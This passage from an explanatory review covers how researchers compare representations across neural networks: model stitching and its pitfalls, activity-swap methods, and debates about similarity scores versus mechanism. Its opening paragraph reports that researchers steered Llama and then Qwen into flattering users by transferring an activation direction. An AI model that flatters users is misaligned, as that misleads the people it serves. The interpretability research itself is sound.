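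Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the shared features. They took a direction in Llama's activity that makes it flatter users and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activity. The translated direction made Qwen flatter users in a similar way. This is better evidence of a shared role than correlated activity is, because the translated direction changed Qwen's behaviour.

### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

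Model stitching also tests whether one network can use another's activity. Researchers run an input through the early layers of network A, convert the result with a simple trained layer, and pass it to the later layers of network B. They leave the rest of both networks unchanged. If the combined network performs well, A's activity must contain information that B's later layers can use. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places.

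However, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, point out that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different information. They cite a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, which showed this with networks trained to use different visual cues.

As a simplified example, suppose every cat in a set of pictures has a red border and every dog has a blue one. Network A learns to use the border, while network B learns to use the animal's shape. The stitching layer can turn A's signal for "red" into B's signal for "cat", so the stitched network labels every picture correctly. But if someone shows the original networks a cat with a blue border, A will label it a dog and B will label it a cat.

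Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. They start with random noise and adjust it until network A represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. In the example, the new image might have a red border but no cat. They train the stitching layer on such images to reproduce B's responses to them, then test it on ordinary pictures. If A and B are insensitive to the same differences between images, B will respond to the new image as it does to the original, and the stitching layer can learn a useful translation. If not, B's responses will be a poor guide for training the layer. In small image networks, this test revealed differences between networks that used different cues. It also showed that ordinary networks are less like networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images than earlier stitching results had suggested.

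Another problem is that a network's activity can contain information the network never uses (Grant 2025, *Model Alignment Search*). Networks A and C in the earlier CKA example both represent an animal's kind and size, but A sorts by kind and C by size. Stitching A's activity into C would work perfectly, because A's second unit supplies the size, but this would not show that A uses size for anything.

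Grant's method restricts the comparison to activity that affects behaviour:

1. For each model, learn a rotation of its activity that separates the part that controls the relevant behaviour from the rest.
2. Run the models on different inputs. One might have counted three objects and the other seven.
3. Replace only the relevant part of the first model's activity with the corresponding part from the second.
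4. Check whether the first model now behaves as if it had counted seven, then try the swap in the other direction.

For models a and b, the new activity in model a is:

hₐ′ = Qₐ⁻¹[(1 − D)Qₐhₐ + DQ_bh_b]

Q is each model's rotation, h is its original activity, and D selects the part to replace. The swap would fail between A and C because changing A's information about size would not change its answers.

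Grant applied the method to small networks trained on counting tasks, such as reproducing the number of items in a sequence or giving the remainder after dividing that number by four. Recurrent networks encoded numbers differently depending on the task, even though all had to keep count. Swaps that succeed in both directions are strong evidence that the two models use the matched activity for the same purpose, though the models may still have computed the count by different steps.

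Grant also developed a version for cases where researchers can record from one system but not intervene in it, such as comparisons with brains. Grant tested this version only on artificial networks.

### How much a score can show about mechanism

Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from similarity alone. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed simple networks mathematically and found that two networks can have similar representations but different functions, or different representations but the same function. Networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights can only use representations suited to the task. Similar representations may therefore reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared function.

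*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to disagree, because it found that networks with almost identical representations nearly always had similar accuracy. But it also found that networks with similar accuracy often had quite different representations. The two papers also measure similarity and function differently, and similar accuracy does not mean that two networks rely on the same information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, similar representations limit how different two networks' mechanisms can be. This gives researchers some reason to use similarity as a guide if the assumptions hold for the models they are comparing.

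*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that measures based on correlated activity cannot determine what a representation is about. In the example of the cats with red borders, correlation cannot show whether a unit represents the cats or the borders. The paper suggests studying how a network uses the representation in a task.

In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes that researchers use well over 30 similarity measures, which suit different questions. Some measure how well one system's activity predicts another's, and the prediction may work in only one direction. Others, like CKA, compare the arrangement of activity and give the same result in both directions. Williams recommends reporting several measures. This is sensible because *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in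 Neural Systems* (2025) finds that different measures often lead to conflicting conclusions.

Williams argues that similarity scores matter only if they lead researchers to a mechanism. In the 1960s, biologists found that mammals with a thicker inner region of the kidney could produce more concentrated urine. This correlation was valuable because it helped confirm how the kidney concentrates urine. By the same reasoning, a high CKA score between two layers is a good reason to investigate them, but it can't replace the investigation.

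The position paper *A Path Already Walked* recommends borrowing another set of tools from neuroscience. Researchers who study brain networks distinguish structural connectivity (physical wiring), functional connectivity (correlated activity) and effective connectivity (the influence of one part on another). In a transformer, the nearest equivalents are weights, correlations between components' activity, and the effects of interventions. The distinction helps explain why fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its weights.

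The paper argues that such comparisons mean little unless researchers first specify the components, the connections, the texts and the chance baseline. For example, they might treat attention heads as points in a network and use interventions to measure the connections between them, then test whether the most connected heads are linked to one another more often than in random networks with the same number of connections per head. The paper warns that each choice about how to construct the network could change the answer. It also specifies in advance what result would count as failure. It reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether these measures would reveal more about transformers than simpler measures do.
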